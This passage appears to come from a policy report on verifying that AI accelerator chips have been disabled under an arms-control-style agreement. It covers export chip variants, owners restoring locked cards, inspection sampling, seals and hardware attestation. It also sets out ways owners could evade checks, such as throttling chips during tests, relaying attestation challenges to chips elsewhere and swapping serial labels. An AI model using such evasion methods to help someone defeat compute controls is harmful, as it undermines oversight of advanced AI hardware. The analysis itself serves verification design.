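Slower links turned out to be a mild handicap. The 2,000-gigabyte exchange takes about two seconds over the H100's links and five over the H800's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s and had designed its software to work around the slow links. V3 was among the strongest openly available models of its time, and DeepSeek did not have to restore the links' full speed to train it.

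By then the US government had already stopped using link speed to decide which chips to control. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the thresholds with new ones that covered the A800 and H800. The stated reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

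Nvidia then made the H20, which is nearly the opposite of the H800. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but full-speed links and more memory. Its memory capacity and bandwidth are what an H100 would have with six active stacks instead of five. For a chip of this density, the lower tier of the 2023 rule began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is just over 1 per cent below that.

Under the roofline model, a program that does 300 operations per byte runs on an H20 at 15 per cent of its speed on an H100. At 30 operations per byte, the H20 reaches 120 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 100 trillion. The H20 is faster for any program that does fewer than about 44 operations per byte, which can include generating text for users. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement applied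 to any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. H20 sales to China resumed that summer.

Each time, Nvidia cut what the rule in force measured and left the rest alone or improved it. That is a sensible way to serve customers within the law. An owner disabling chips under a treaty would have the same incentive to give up only what the treaty's definition of counted capability required.

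Nvidia also sold a gaming card with reduced performance in China. The standard RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, above the 4,800 threshold. The Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, has 14,592 cores instead of 16,384, which gives it a TPP of about 4,700 at the same clock speed. An owner could have exceeded 4,800 by raising the clock speed 2 per cent. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia planned to restrict overclocking on the card for this reason.

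#### A chip with one die missing

In 2025 Nvidia was planning an export version of its Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. Mezha.Media's *NVIDIA розробляє новий та швидший чип для Китаю на архітектурі Blackwell*, a Ukrainian article relaying a Reuters report, describes a chip with one die instead of the flagship B300's two, and so about half the computing power. The chip would have kept high-bandwidth memory and NVLink.

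This is the most interesting of the designs for a treaty. An inspector who removed the lid could count the dies, and an owner would need a second die and an advanced packaging plant to reverse the reduction. It is only a partial model for disabling existing chips, because Nvidia would have left the die out at the factory rather than removing it from a finished package. The chip also never reached the market as an approved export, since Washington never agreed to Blackwell sales in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

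China got the H200 instead, and the January 2026 rule let Nvidia apply to sell it at full performance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Interim chief executive Colette Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia had since stopped shipping them, but gave no reason (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). At the time, the US government still allowed sales of the H200 and the H20 to vetted Chinese-owned firms, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

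#### Who vouches for the reduction

The 2022 rule defined a chip's speed as the highest value its manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure". It also covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links. The second phrase would be useful in a treaty because it counts a chip by any setting its owner could choose, but it does not address owners who replace parts.

Nvidia's answer closely followed the wording of the government's test. A spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022). The company did not explain how it had fixed the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* speculated that Nvidia had used a lock like the one on its gaming cards, and said the company seemed confident that a state could not break it.

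The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment to China, so the government no longer relies only on the seller's word. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory choose the sample. The tests happen before export, so they can confirm a chip's performance when it leaves the country but not whether its owner modifies it later.

It is unclear whether anyone has restored an A800, H800 or H20 to full speed. A Chinese company that managed it would have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would invite tighter rules on the next export version. The known cases of owners undoing a performance reduction involve consumer products and mining cards, whose owners had less to lose by publishing.

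### Disabled parts that owners switched back on

AMD sold some of its Phenom II and Athlon II processors with cores switched off. From 2009, owners found they could sometimes re-enable these cores. Other attempts failed because the cores were faulty and AMD had switched them off as part of binning.

The next case is a limiter that slowed only one kind of work. In 2021 people were buying gaming cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant running the same calculation over and over to earn coins. Nvidia added a limiter to new gaming cards that slowed this calculation without affecting games. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released software without the limit for one model, and by May 2022 miners had regained full speed across the range. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so although the limiter failed, it had slowed miners for much of the period in which Nvidia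 needed it to.

The third case matters most because the product contained a data-centre die. As well as adding the limiter, Nvidia sold cards made only for mining. The top model, the CMP 170HX, used the A100's die with 70 of the 128 core blocks switched on. Buyers could use 8 or 10 gigabytes of its high-bandwidth memory, although a card sold as having 8 gigabytes physically held close to 80. Nvidia had also slowed the card's arithmetic and its connection to the server.

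By summer 2026, owners had restored up to 64 gigabytes of memory and much of the arithmetic speed on these cards. In November 2026, a researcher reported restoring up to 80 gigabytes and 120 to 126 core blocks.

A restored card can therefore have more working core blocks than an A100. At the A100's clock speed, 126 blocks would give a TPP of about 5,800, compared with 4,992 for the full-price A100. The evidence for the restored card's speed is thin, as TechRadar stresses. It comes from one benchmark, in which the card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second and an A100 reached about 72.5. The benchmark did not use the special units that do most AI work.

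The earlier, partial restoration has better measurements. A user of Nvidia's developer forum tested eight rented cards in July 2026 and posted the results in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. On 16-bit numbers, using the special units, each card did 162.7 trillion operations per second, roughly half the A100's rated speed. On 32-bit numbers it did 12.6 trillion, up from 0.39 trillion, a 32-fold gain. An A100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but each card did only 44 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the restoration had not removed the limit on 8-bit speed.

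The links between cards were still not fully working in November because they needed further work on the circuit board. Limits were easier to remove when the hardware was complete than when parts were missing or altered.

Nvidia introduced the card in 2021, so its main limits lasted about five years, but for much of that time few people had any reason to attack them. The card cost $4,300 new and later sold second-hand for around $250, according to Tom's Hardware. Then a memory shortage made its 80 hidden gigabytes valuable, and the price passed $1,000 once buyers heard about the first restoration. A mark that holds while chips are plentiful may fail when they become scarce, and a cap on stockpiles would make them scarce.

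TechRadar reports that restoring a card to the November standard took between one and 48 hours and needed physical work and adjustment on each card. Mistakes were permanent. One of the ten cards the researcher examined had only 64 gigabytes of working memory. A workforce able to handle 1,000 chips at a time around the clock would need between four and 200 days to restore a stockpile of 100,000. That might be feasible for a government, though not for a hobbyist. Nvidia can do little about cards it has already sold, because the weakness is in the silicon.

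### Commercial locks and state resources

None of these locks had to resist a government. Nvidia wanted miners to leave gaming cards alone, and wanted data centres to pay for an A100 instead of buying a mining card, so its locks only had to be enough trouble that most customers wouldn't bother to break them. Nvidia could therefore leave most of the mining card's memory in the package and switch it off. A state that had to persuade a rival could take the memory out, so the mining card's failure is weaker evidence against removing parts than against switching them off.

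The people who beat the locks were mostly hobbyists, miners and independent researchers with modest equipment. They could not order a chip factory to hand over its design files, as a government might, so a state could do at least as much as they did. A state would also not publish its successes, as hobbyists tend to, so a lock with no publicly known defeat may still be unsound.

The evidence on export versions seems more useful, because Nvidia risked breaking the law if the limits were weak and its customers included some of the largest companies in China. But those customers didn't have to restore the chips' full performance. They could rent or smuggle unrestricted chips, or train on the reduced ones as DeepSeek did. Under a cap that both sides enforced, owners would have fewer alternatives and might try harder to restore their chips.

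### Memory moved, added and salvaged

The memory chips on a gaming card sit on the circuit board around the package, and there is now a trade in adding more. The RTX 4090 comes with 24 gigabytes. In Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*, a technician moves the die and its twelve memory chips from a finished card to a new board that takes 48 gigabytes. The kit costs about $142, and the technician got the extra memory free from broken cards. The work requires specialised soldering skills and good tools.

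Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes another converted card, which has memory on both sides of the board in a layout like that of the older RTX 3090. The reviewer thought the board well designed. Someone had to design it around a die that Nvidia sold for use on a different board, which takes more than repair-shop improvisation.

The trade in converted cards is also large. According to Overclock3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D*, large cloud computing platforms use them in high volumes, including the export version. TweakTown describes converted 32-gigabyte RTX 4080s as a proper segment of China's second-hand market. Buyers want the extra memory to run larger AI models. At two bytes per weight, 48 gigabytes holds a model of 24 billion weights, while 24 gigabytes holds one of 12 billion.

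Removing memory from a circuit board would be a poor way to mark an AI chip as disabled, because workshops already replace memory cheaply and can fit more than the card had when new. As with missing link connectors, the mark would also stay behind if someone moved the die to another board.

HBM is harder to salvage because it sits inside the package. The best-known claim that it has been recovered comes from a SemiAnalysis report on desoldered HBM, but those packages were probably designed to be taken apart. According to the copy of the report on SemiWiki, the US ban covered HBM sold by itself, but a finished chip containing HBM could still go to China if it stayed within the performance limits. The cheap logic die in these packages was therefore there mainly to make the memory legal to export.

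In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights reported that it had taken apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and found components from Samsung and SK Hynix, along with an older generation of HBM (Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)). The finding is equally consistent with salvage and with ordinary purchases before the ban. There is no good public evidence that anyone has recovered HBM in quantity from accelerators designed to stay in one piece.

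The trade in gaming cards grew because the dies were plentiful, the memory was cheap and a board workshop could do the work. With accelerators stripped of HBM, the dies would be plentiful, but the memory would not be cheap and a board workshop could not install it. To keep these obstacles in place, an agreement would have to cover both the removed stacks and the HBM in packages whose logic die is too weak to count under the agreement. Otherwise an owner could legally store replacement HBM in cheap chips and remove it when needed.

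## Inspection evidence: checking a disabled chip by imaging, testing and sampling

An inspector can check a chip declared disabled by running it and measuring its speed, or by looking for the part that should be missing or broken. Running the chip is quick and cheap, but a slow result is very weak evidence that it has been disabled. Looking for the missing or broken part can provide much stronger evidence, although the inspector has to destroy the chip to see some marks.

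### Why a slow chip may still be a working one

A performance test sets a lower limit on what a chip can do. A chip that reaches 300 trillion operations per second during an inspection might run faster at other times, because the owner can temporarily slow it, for example by lowering its clock speed in firmware, switching off part of its memory or restricting the cooling until the chip automatically slows to avoid overheating.

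Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card illustrates how large the error can be. An inspector who tested it in 2021 would have measured its speed on 32-bit numbers accurately but underestimated its capability by a factor of 32. Owners later showed this by removing some of the card's limits.

Inspectors could bring their own server and programs, which would rule out some of these tricks. But the chip would still run its manufacturer's firmware, which might slow only one kind of work, as Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining did. A government that controlled a manufacturer could order firmware that detected the inspectors' tests and slowed only those. Power readings have a similar weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests logging a chip's power draw with sensors outside it, but a low reading only shows that the chip was not working hard at the time.

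A performance test can therefore expose a false declaration but cannot confirm a true one. It is still worth running, because if a chip declared to be below a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 reaches 15,000, inspectors quickly know the declaration is false.

A structural check looks for the absence of a part the chip needs, because that absence limits the chip's performance. If an H100 package contains no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), no firmware setting can restore its memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second. The inspector does not have to run the chip or trust anyone's account of its settings. The check fails if something else can do the missing part's job. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, can partly make up for missing memory by using memory from the processor beside it.

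### Looking, weighing and X-raying

An inspector who looks under the heat sink for missing memory stacks learns almost nothing secret, since chip makers publish pictures of their packages. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A visual check also cannot distinguish a working stack from a dummy.

Weighing would be cheaper still, but it is poor evidence. A memory stack is roughly 11 millimetres square and 0.7 millimetres thick, or about 0.2 grams of silicon, so removing all five from an H100 would lighten it by about a gram. A laboratory balance could detect that on a bare package, but silicon dummies would restore the weight. If the package were still on its board under a heavy heat sink, a different amount of thermal paste could hide the change.

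X-rays can show what a block of silicon contains. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial X-ray tomography tools, which build a three-dimensional image from many angles, typically resolve details between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre. The solder contacts under a memory stack are tens of micrometres apart. A whole accelerator is large and absorbs a lot of X-rays, so the images would probably be coarser, but even a resolution ten times worse would separate the contacts. The images would show contacts and layers of dies in a working stack, and presumably little inside a dummy.

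An X-ray image at that scale shows the layout of the package. That layout is hardly secret for any accelerator sold on the open market, because firms such as TechInsights already buy chips and take them apart.

Fuses are much harder to image. The conducting strip is likely to be well under a micrometre wide, at or below the limit of commercial tools. The finer methods in the table come from Fonseca and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from *New X-ray world record*, an account by the Paul Scherrer Institute, the Swiss research centre that holds the record.

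| Method | Resolution | What happens to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial X-ray tomography | 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre | Can stay whole |
| NIST laboratory tool | 75 to 80 nanometres | Technicians thin it to about 12 micrometres |
| Paul Scherrer Institute, flat samples | 18.9 nanometres | No need to cut out an isolated fragment |
| Paul Scherrer Institute, record image | 4 nanometres | Technicians cut out a fragment under 5 micrometres wide |
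| Electron microscopy, layer by layer | A few nanometres | Destroyed |

The NIST tool took just over 10 hours to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of an old type of chip, though the team estimates that it could have produced images of comparable quality in less than two hours. The Swiss method needs a synchrotron, a building-sized X-ray source. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022, *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*) used one in Britain to scan a cube 20 micrometres on each side in less than three hours.

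An inspector could not search a whole die in this way. Nvidia's A100 die has an area of 826 square millimetres, so covering it with 20-micrometre cubes would take about two million scans, or roughly 700 years at three hours each. Even a single flat picture of the whole die would take 35 days at 273 square micrometres per second, the fastest rate that Batey and colleagues reached.

If the manufacturer disclosed where the fuse was, one small X-ray scan might be enough. But most of these X-ray methods require a thinned or cut sample, which would ruin a finished accelerator, so they offer little advantage over the electron microscope for marks on the die.

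### Electrical readout and destructive examination

Reading a chip's fuses electrically should take seconds and reveals only settings, such as which cores are off. But the values usually come through the chip's own firmware, which could misreport them. Inspectors could bypass the firmware by connecting test equipment directly to the package's contacts, as the factory does, but they would need the manufacturer's test documents. These are commercial secrets and would also help anyone trying to switch the cores back on.

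Destructive examination does not rely on the firmware. A laboratory takes the die out of its package, strips away its layers a few nanometres at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. The images can show whether a fuse strip has a gap or a laser has cut a wire. The Paul Scherrer Institute describes the process as very complex and delicate.

It could also address the harder problem of whether the circuits between the fuse and the cores are sound. Tracing them would require lengthy reverse engineering, but they should be the same on every chip of a given model, so a laboratory could trace them once and then look only for the broken strip on each sampled chip. Similarly, in New START's exhibitions, the other side studied the first converted bomber of a type closely and checked later ones only for their distinguishing features.

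Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues' framework for auditing AI developers, in which destructive tests of hardware samples appear only at the highest of four levels. Brundage and colleagues consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Their judgment covers the whole level, which also requires short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception, so it does not mean that microscopy is immature. Chip factories already use microscopy to find faults.

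The cost of the chips is modest. A sample of 299 would cost about $9 million at an assumed $30,000 each, and disabled chips are worth less than that assumed price. Laboratory time would be the larger constraint, since each die needs skilled preparation.

The images reveal far more than an X-ray of the chip's package does. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024), the research article behind the Swiss record, reports that the method made it possible to study a chip's design and manufacture down to individual transistors. An electron microscope can do the same. Either method can therefore expose secrets that belong to the chip's designer and manufacturer, such as Nvidia and its supplier, who may not own the chip.

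How much destructive sampling reveals depends on the chip. A rival that can buy an H200 can already cut one open, so letting its inspectors do so under an agreement reveals little. Cutting open a chip that a company designs for its own data centres and never sells could reveal more. If a manufacturer stored the same key in the fuses of every chip of a given model, cutting open a sample might also expose that key and weaken the security of the chips still in use. One solution would be for a neutral laboratory to examine the sample and report only whether the mark is present. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists privacy-preserving inspection methods among the main preparations that governments should make before they negotiate.

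### How many chips to check

No inspectorate could dissect every chip, so it would have to draw a random sample. Suppose a state declares 50,000 chips disabled and 1 per cent of them, or 500, still work. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is really disabled is 0.99, and the chance that n of them all are is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. Inspectors want that number to fall below 0.05, so that they have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a working chip. The general formula is:

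n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f × s)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one false item, f is the share of false items in the pool, and s is the chance that the check detects a false item when one is inspected. With p at 0.95, f at 0.01 and a perfect check (s = 1), the sample size n is 299. If the check misses half of the false items inspected (s = 0.5), n doubles to 598.

| Working chips among 50,000 declared disabled | Sample with a perfect check | Sample if the check misses half |
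|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (4.1 per cent) | 72 | 145 |
| 500 (1 per cent) | 299 | 598 |
| 50 (0.1 per cent) | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The first row uses the number of chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. If an agreement aims only to prevent a hidden cluster of that size, a sample of 72 chips is enough. Detecting 50 working chips takes a sample about 40 times as large, and 50 accelerators would add little to a large stockpile. Negotiators should therefore first decide how many working chips falsely declared as disabled would matter.

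The required sample also grows with the pool. If 500 of a million declared chips (0.05 per cent) work, finding one of them with the same confidence takes 5,990 checks. Baker considers a world with 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needs 10,000 of them. A 90 per cent chance of detection would require examining about 580,000 chips a year. For comparison, he estimates that nuclear inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in their physical inventories.

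#### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Doubling the sample from 299 to 598 assumes that the check misses false items at random, as when an inspector overlooks a poorly hidden repair half the time. A larger sample does not help if the owner has found a way to make every restored chip pass. For example, if software can switch the cores on while the fuse remains blown, a search for blown fuses will approve all 500 working chips, even if inspectors examine all 50,000.

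Larger samples make false alarms more likely. If a check wrongly flags one in every thousand correctly declared chips, a sample of 299 has a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a sample of 2,995 has a 95 per cent chance. An agreement would therefore need a second, more reliable check of flagged chips before anyone alleged a violation. For example, inspectors could X-ray chips to check that memory had been removed, then dissect any that were flagged.

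The sample must also be random, and the owner must not be able to change the chips after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that the US government pick exported chips by serial number and require their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is meant to show that the chips were still in the country. It would be weaker evidence that chips had already been disabled, because an owner with the equipment to blow the fuses could easily disable a few hundred chips in two days. Removing memory from that many packages in the same time would be much harder.

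If an owner can apply a mark quickly, inspectors would have to choose the chips on site and take custody of them at once. Baker suggests a related rule that data centres and stores keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. Otherwise an operator could always claim that the chips inspectors asked for had just left.

### Proving that it is the same chip

Inspecting a sampled chip is useful only if it is the chip that was requested. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large AI training runs, would have inspectors start by checking that the chip's serial number matches the one requested. Manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, so an inspector can read it physically and electronically. Inspectors could visit the chip or have its server sent to a neutral site.

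A label on the outside is much weaker evidence. In 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three men accused of diverting AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that cameras filmed one of the men and an accomplice removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China, and prosecutors say the dummies later fooled a U.S. Commerce Department audit.

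Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works. That advice fails when the owner has declared the equipment disabled, because the inspector expects it not to work. A cheat under a chip agreement could keep the real accelerators and present broken or counterfeit ones with matching labels, which may be easier than faking working chips.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen and confirming identity through a signed report from the powered-on chip. This may not be possible for thoroughly disabled chips, since an H100 without its memory might not start at all and so could not produce the report.

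Inspectors would need a physical fingerprint, a random detail of the object that is hard to copy. They could photograph a patch of the package under a microscope when the owner disables the chip, then check the patch against the photograph at later visits. The patch should be on a part that the owner cannot transfer to another package, which rules out a removable lid.

Random variation inside a chip can serve the same purpose. Securing Industry's *Sandia unveils cryptographic tamper protection*, a trade-press article, describes a seal from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, that derives a digital key from tiny manufacturing differences in its own circuits. This technique, called a physically unclonable function, identifies the seal rather than the goods inside. Inspectors could attach such a seal to a container of disabled chips, but fingerprinting an accelerator by its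 own circuits would require part of it to keep working.

### Seals and repeat visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals nuclear material so that inspectors don't have to measure it again at every visit. Its traditional metal seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap that closes on a loop of wire. The cap and base have unique markings on their inner surfaces, according to the IAEA, so a substitute would not match the record. An intact seal means that whatever it encloses is as the inspectors left it.

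Inspectors have to send the metal seal back to headquarters for checking. A newer design in aluminium and polycarbonate has unique patterns etched into its parts, and the IAEA says inspectors can verify it in the field. The agency also uses a seal called COBRA, a loop of optical fibre with many cores. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, and a camera records the pattern made by light shone through the cable. At the next visit the inspector compares a new image with the old one. The IAEA says it uses about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually alongside metal ones.

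Seals would suit disabled chips in storage. If 50,000 chips sat in crates of 50, inspectors could sample them once, seal the crates and afterwards check only the 1,000 seals. Baker reports that the IAEA verified 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, so the workload would be small. But an intact seal shows only that a crate has not been opened since inspectors closed it. If their sampling had missed 500 working chips, checking the seals in later years would not reveal them.

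Chips that remain in use after conversion are harder to seal. An inspector could seal each server's case, but technicians would have to break some seals for repairs. With eight accelerators per server, 50,000 chips would need 6,250 seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, technicians would have a legitimate reason to open a case about 225 times a year. Each time, inspectors would have to examine the new chip and reseal the server, or cameras would have to record the work.

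Cameras can record what happens between visits. The IAEA keeps its cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of another. They also warn that someone could replace a live feed with AI-generated video. A recorded break in a seal would at least show inspectors where to look.

The interval between visits should be shorter than the time an owner needs to restore a useful number of chips. If a software update can restore them, no practical schedule is frequent enough, because the owner could restore the chips after one visit and disable them again before the next. If restoring them takes months at an advanced packaging plant, two visits a year might be enough. Inspectors need a new sample at each visit if they want a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation that began since the previous one. Monthly visits with samples of 299 would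 mean checking 3,588 chips a year.

Baker's estimate suggests that sampling would cause little disruption. He assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. On that basis, one sample of 299 would use 29,900 chip-days, or about 0.16 per cent of the yearly capacity of 50,000 chips. Monthly visits would use about 2 per cent, and sampling stored chips would take up no working time.

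### Why satellites cannot do this

A satellite could not see the mark on an accelerator, even one left in the open like a parked bomber. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that advanced commercial satellites have a resolution finer than one metre. That is enough to identify cooling units outside a data centre, but an accelerator package is only a few centimetres across and would be smaller than a single pixel.

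Satellites can still help find sites that an owner has not declared, which sampling would miss because it covers only the declared pool. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early focus on declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1990s.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to hide. If all 50,000 supposedly disabled chips were H200s running at full power, they would draw 35 megawatts, and the heat would be conspicuous coming from a building listed as a warehouse. The 500 working chips in the sampling example would draw only 350 kilowatts, which could be mistaken for the load of an ordinary commercial building.

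## Hardware attestation: what a chip can prove about itself

Dissecting 299 chips from a declared pool of 50,000 would leave the other 49,701 unexamined. Hardware attestation could help inspectors check those that still run, because each chip signs an electronic report on its own identity and state, and verifying a signature takes almost no computation. If all 50,000 chips reported once an hour, inspectors' computers would have to check about 14 reports a second.

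An owner who declares a chip disabled claims that it is a genuine chip of the declared model, that it is disabled now, and that it cannot be re-enabled. Attestation is already good evidence that a chip is genuine. It could also be good evidence of the chip's present state, although current attestation reports omit most of what an agreement on disabled chips would need. Attestation is no evidence that the chip cannot be re-enabled, because that depends on the design of its circuits.

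### From the factory key to the signed report

Chip makers developed attestation for cloud customers, who cannot see the accelerators they rent and may not trust the provider's staff. Nvidia built it into the H100 as part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data as it travels to and from the chip. Nvidia publishes only overviews of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) filled in much of the detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing it with the company's patents and open code.

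Attestation relies on pairs of keys. The chip signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device.

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret unique to the chip, the Device Identity Key, into its fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only a security processor on the chip can read the secret.
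2. When the chip starts, code in read-only memory runs first, and the chip checks the next layer of firmware before running it. It also takes a hash of the firmware, a short value that any change to the firmware would alter, and mixes the hash with the fused secret to produce an attestation key.
3. The verifier, a program acting for the customer, collects five certificates. They link the attestation key to the device's identity key, and the identity key to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
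4. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has not used before.
5. The chip signs and returns a report containing that number, 64 measurement records and details of its firmware and driver versions. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It then fetches Nvidia's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. If any value differs, the verifier concludes that the chip is not in the expected state.

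The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old report. A report saved in January, while the chip was disabled, would contain the wrong number if the owner presented it in June.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips follow the same pattern. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier checks one report from the server's processor, on the software that started there, and another from the accelerator. The accelerator releases the keys for the encrypted session only after these checks succeed.

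The chip's own report does not cover all the software that controls it. One user of Nvidia's developer forum loaded a modified driver and found that verification still passed. A reply in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explained that the chip measures its fuses and the firmware it runs, but not the driver on the server. If an owner limited a chip's speed through the driver, the chip's report would show neither the limit nor its removal.

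### What the reports leave out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 results that the company's software returns for each chip it verifies. (Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, short for graphics processing units.) About two-thirds concern the check itself, such as whether a signature is valid or a reference file has arrived. The table compares the rest with what inspectors of disabled chips would want to know.

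| Fact about the chip | Nvidia's verified results |
|---|---|
| Model and unique identity | Included |
| Firmware and driver versions | Included |
| Measurements match the reference values | Included, as pass or fail |
| Debugging functions on or off | Included |
| Fuse settings | No separate value |
| Number of active core blocks | Not included |
| Memory size and bandwidth | Not included |
| Links | Optional identifiers for connections to switch chips; no speed or number of working links |

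The forum reply states that fuses are among the signed measurements, but not which fuses. The ones that switch off cores probably play no part in the comparison with reference values. The H100's logic die has 144 core blocks, of which the best version uses 132, and the 12 that are off differ from die to die because defects land at random. The number of possible patterns is:

144! / (12! × 132!) ≈ 10¹⁷

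Nvidia may restrict which blocks it switches off together, but there would still be far too many patterns for one reference value to match them all.

Nvidia is more open about the chips that connect its servers to a network. Its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes each measurement for the ConnectX-9. One is a hash of the hardware configuration, and another is a hash of the "instance-based" hardware configuration, which presumably covers settings that vary from chip to chip. The ConnectX-9 reports both, but the reference file includes neither, so a verifier would have nothing from Nvidia to compare them with. The reference file for the older ConnectX-8 includes the general hash but not the instance-based one, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

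These omissions make sense given attestation's original purpose. In its guide to the still older ConnectX-7, Nvidia says the reference file covers only measurements that affect the device's security. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes the accelerator check as a way to identify software versions and possible vulnerabilities. A cloud customer wants to know whether someone has planted malicious firmware, but can count the cores without attestation by running a program.

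Under the present system, the owner of an H100 could blow the fuses for another 92 core blocks and the chip would probably still pass verification. If verification did cover those fuses, the chip would fail, and the verifier could not tell it from a chip with corrupted firmware. In either case, attestation would not show that the chip was disabled.

A hash of hardware settings could still be useful without a reference value from the manufacturer. Inspectors could record a chip's hash just after watching the owner disable the chip, and an identical hash a year later would show that the measured settings were the same. They could not work out the settings from the hash alone. To learn them, they would need a list of the settings the hash covers, or they would have to dissect a chip with the same hash.

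### Genuine, disabled now, disabled for good

A valid signature shows that the signer holds a key that Nvidia placed in a genuine chip. This is much better evidence than a serial-number sticker, which someone can move to a dummy server with a hair dryer. But the signature does not show where the chip is. An owner could present an empty package and pass the inspector's random number over a network to a genuine chip in another building, which would sign it.

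Timing limits how far away the other chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers could locate chips this way for less than $1 million over several years. Such a network could show that a chip had not left a large country, but not that it was in the room. To place the chip within 10 metres, the reply would have to arrive within 67 nanoseconds, far less than a chip needs to compute a signature. Inspectors would instead have to connect their own computer directly to the chip, with no other network path to it.

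A signed report on a chip's present state is only as reliable as the code that measures that state. On the H100, the chain of code starts with a read-only layer that the owner cannot replace, and the chip checks each later layer before running it. If the report included the number of active core blocks and the chain was sound, the number would be correct when signed, but it might be out of date an hour later if the owner had loaded different firmware.

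Visits alone cannot catch an owner who restores chips with a software update and reverses it before the next inspection. Hourly reports would help by leaving the owner less than an hour to use the restored chips before the next report was due. They could therefore make a firmware limit tamper-evident, if the agreement required the owner to explain any missing report. Hourly reporting would suit chips in service better than chips in storage, which would have to stay powered and connected.

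Permanence is different because it concerns every state the chip could reach, including ones nobody has tried. The CMP 170HX mining card shows how a report could be accurate and still mislead. A signed report from 2021 that gave 70 active core blocks would have been true, but no one could have predicted from it that a researcher would have at least 120 working five years later.

Inspections under START I and New START had the same limitation, since each could confirm a converted bomber's condition only on the day it took place. Inspectors judged how hard a bomber would be to restore by looking at welds and missing parts. For a chip, the equivalent evidence is the circuit design and a microscope image confirming that the chip matches it.

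### What a report of lasting disablement would need

A useful report would combine facts about the chip's present settings with enough information to tie the chip to a design that inspectors had already studied. It would need to contain:

- the number of active core blocks, memory stacks and links, and the number physically present, as plain values instead of hashes;
- the highest clock speed and the number formats that the settings allow;
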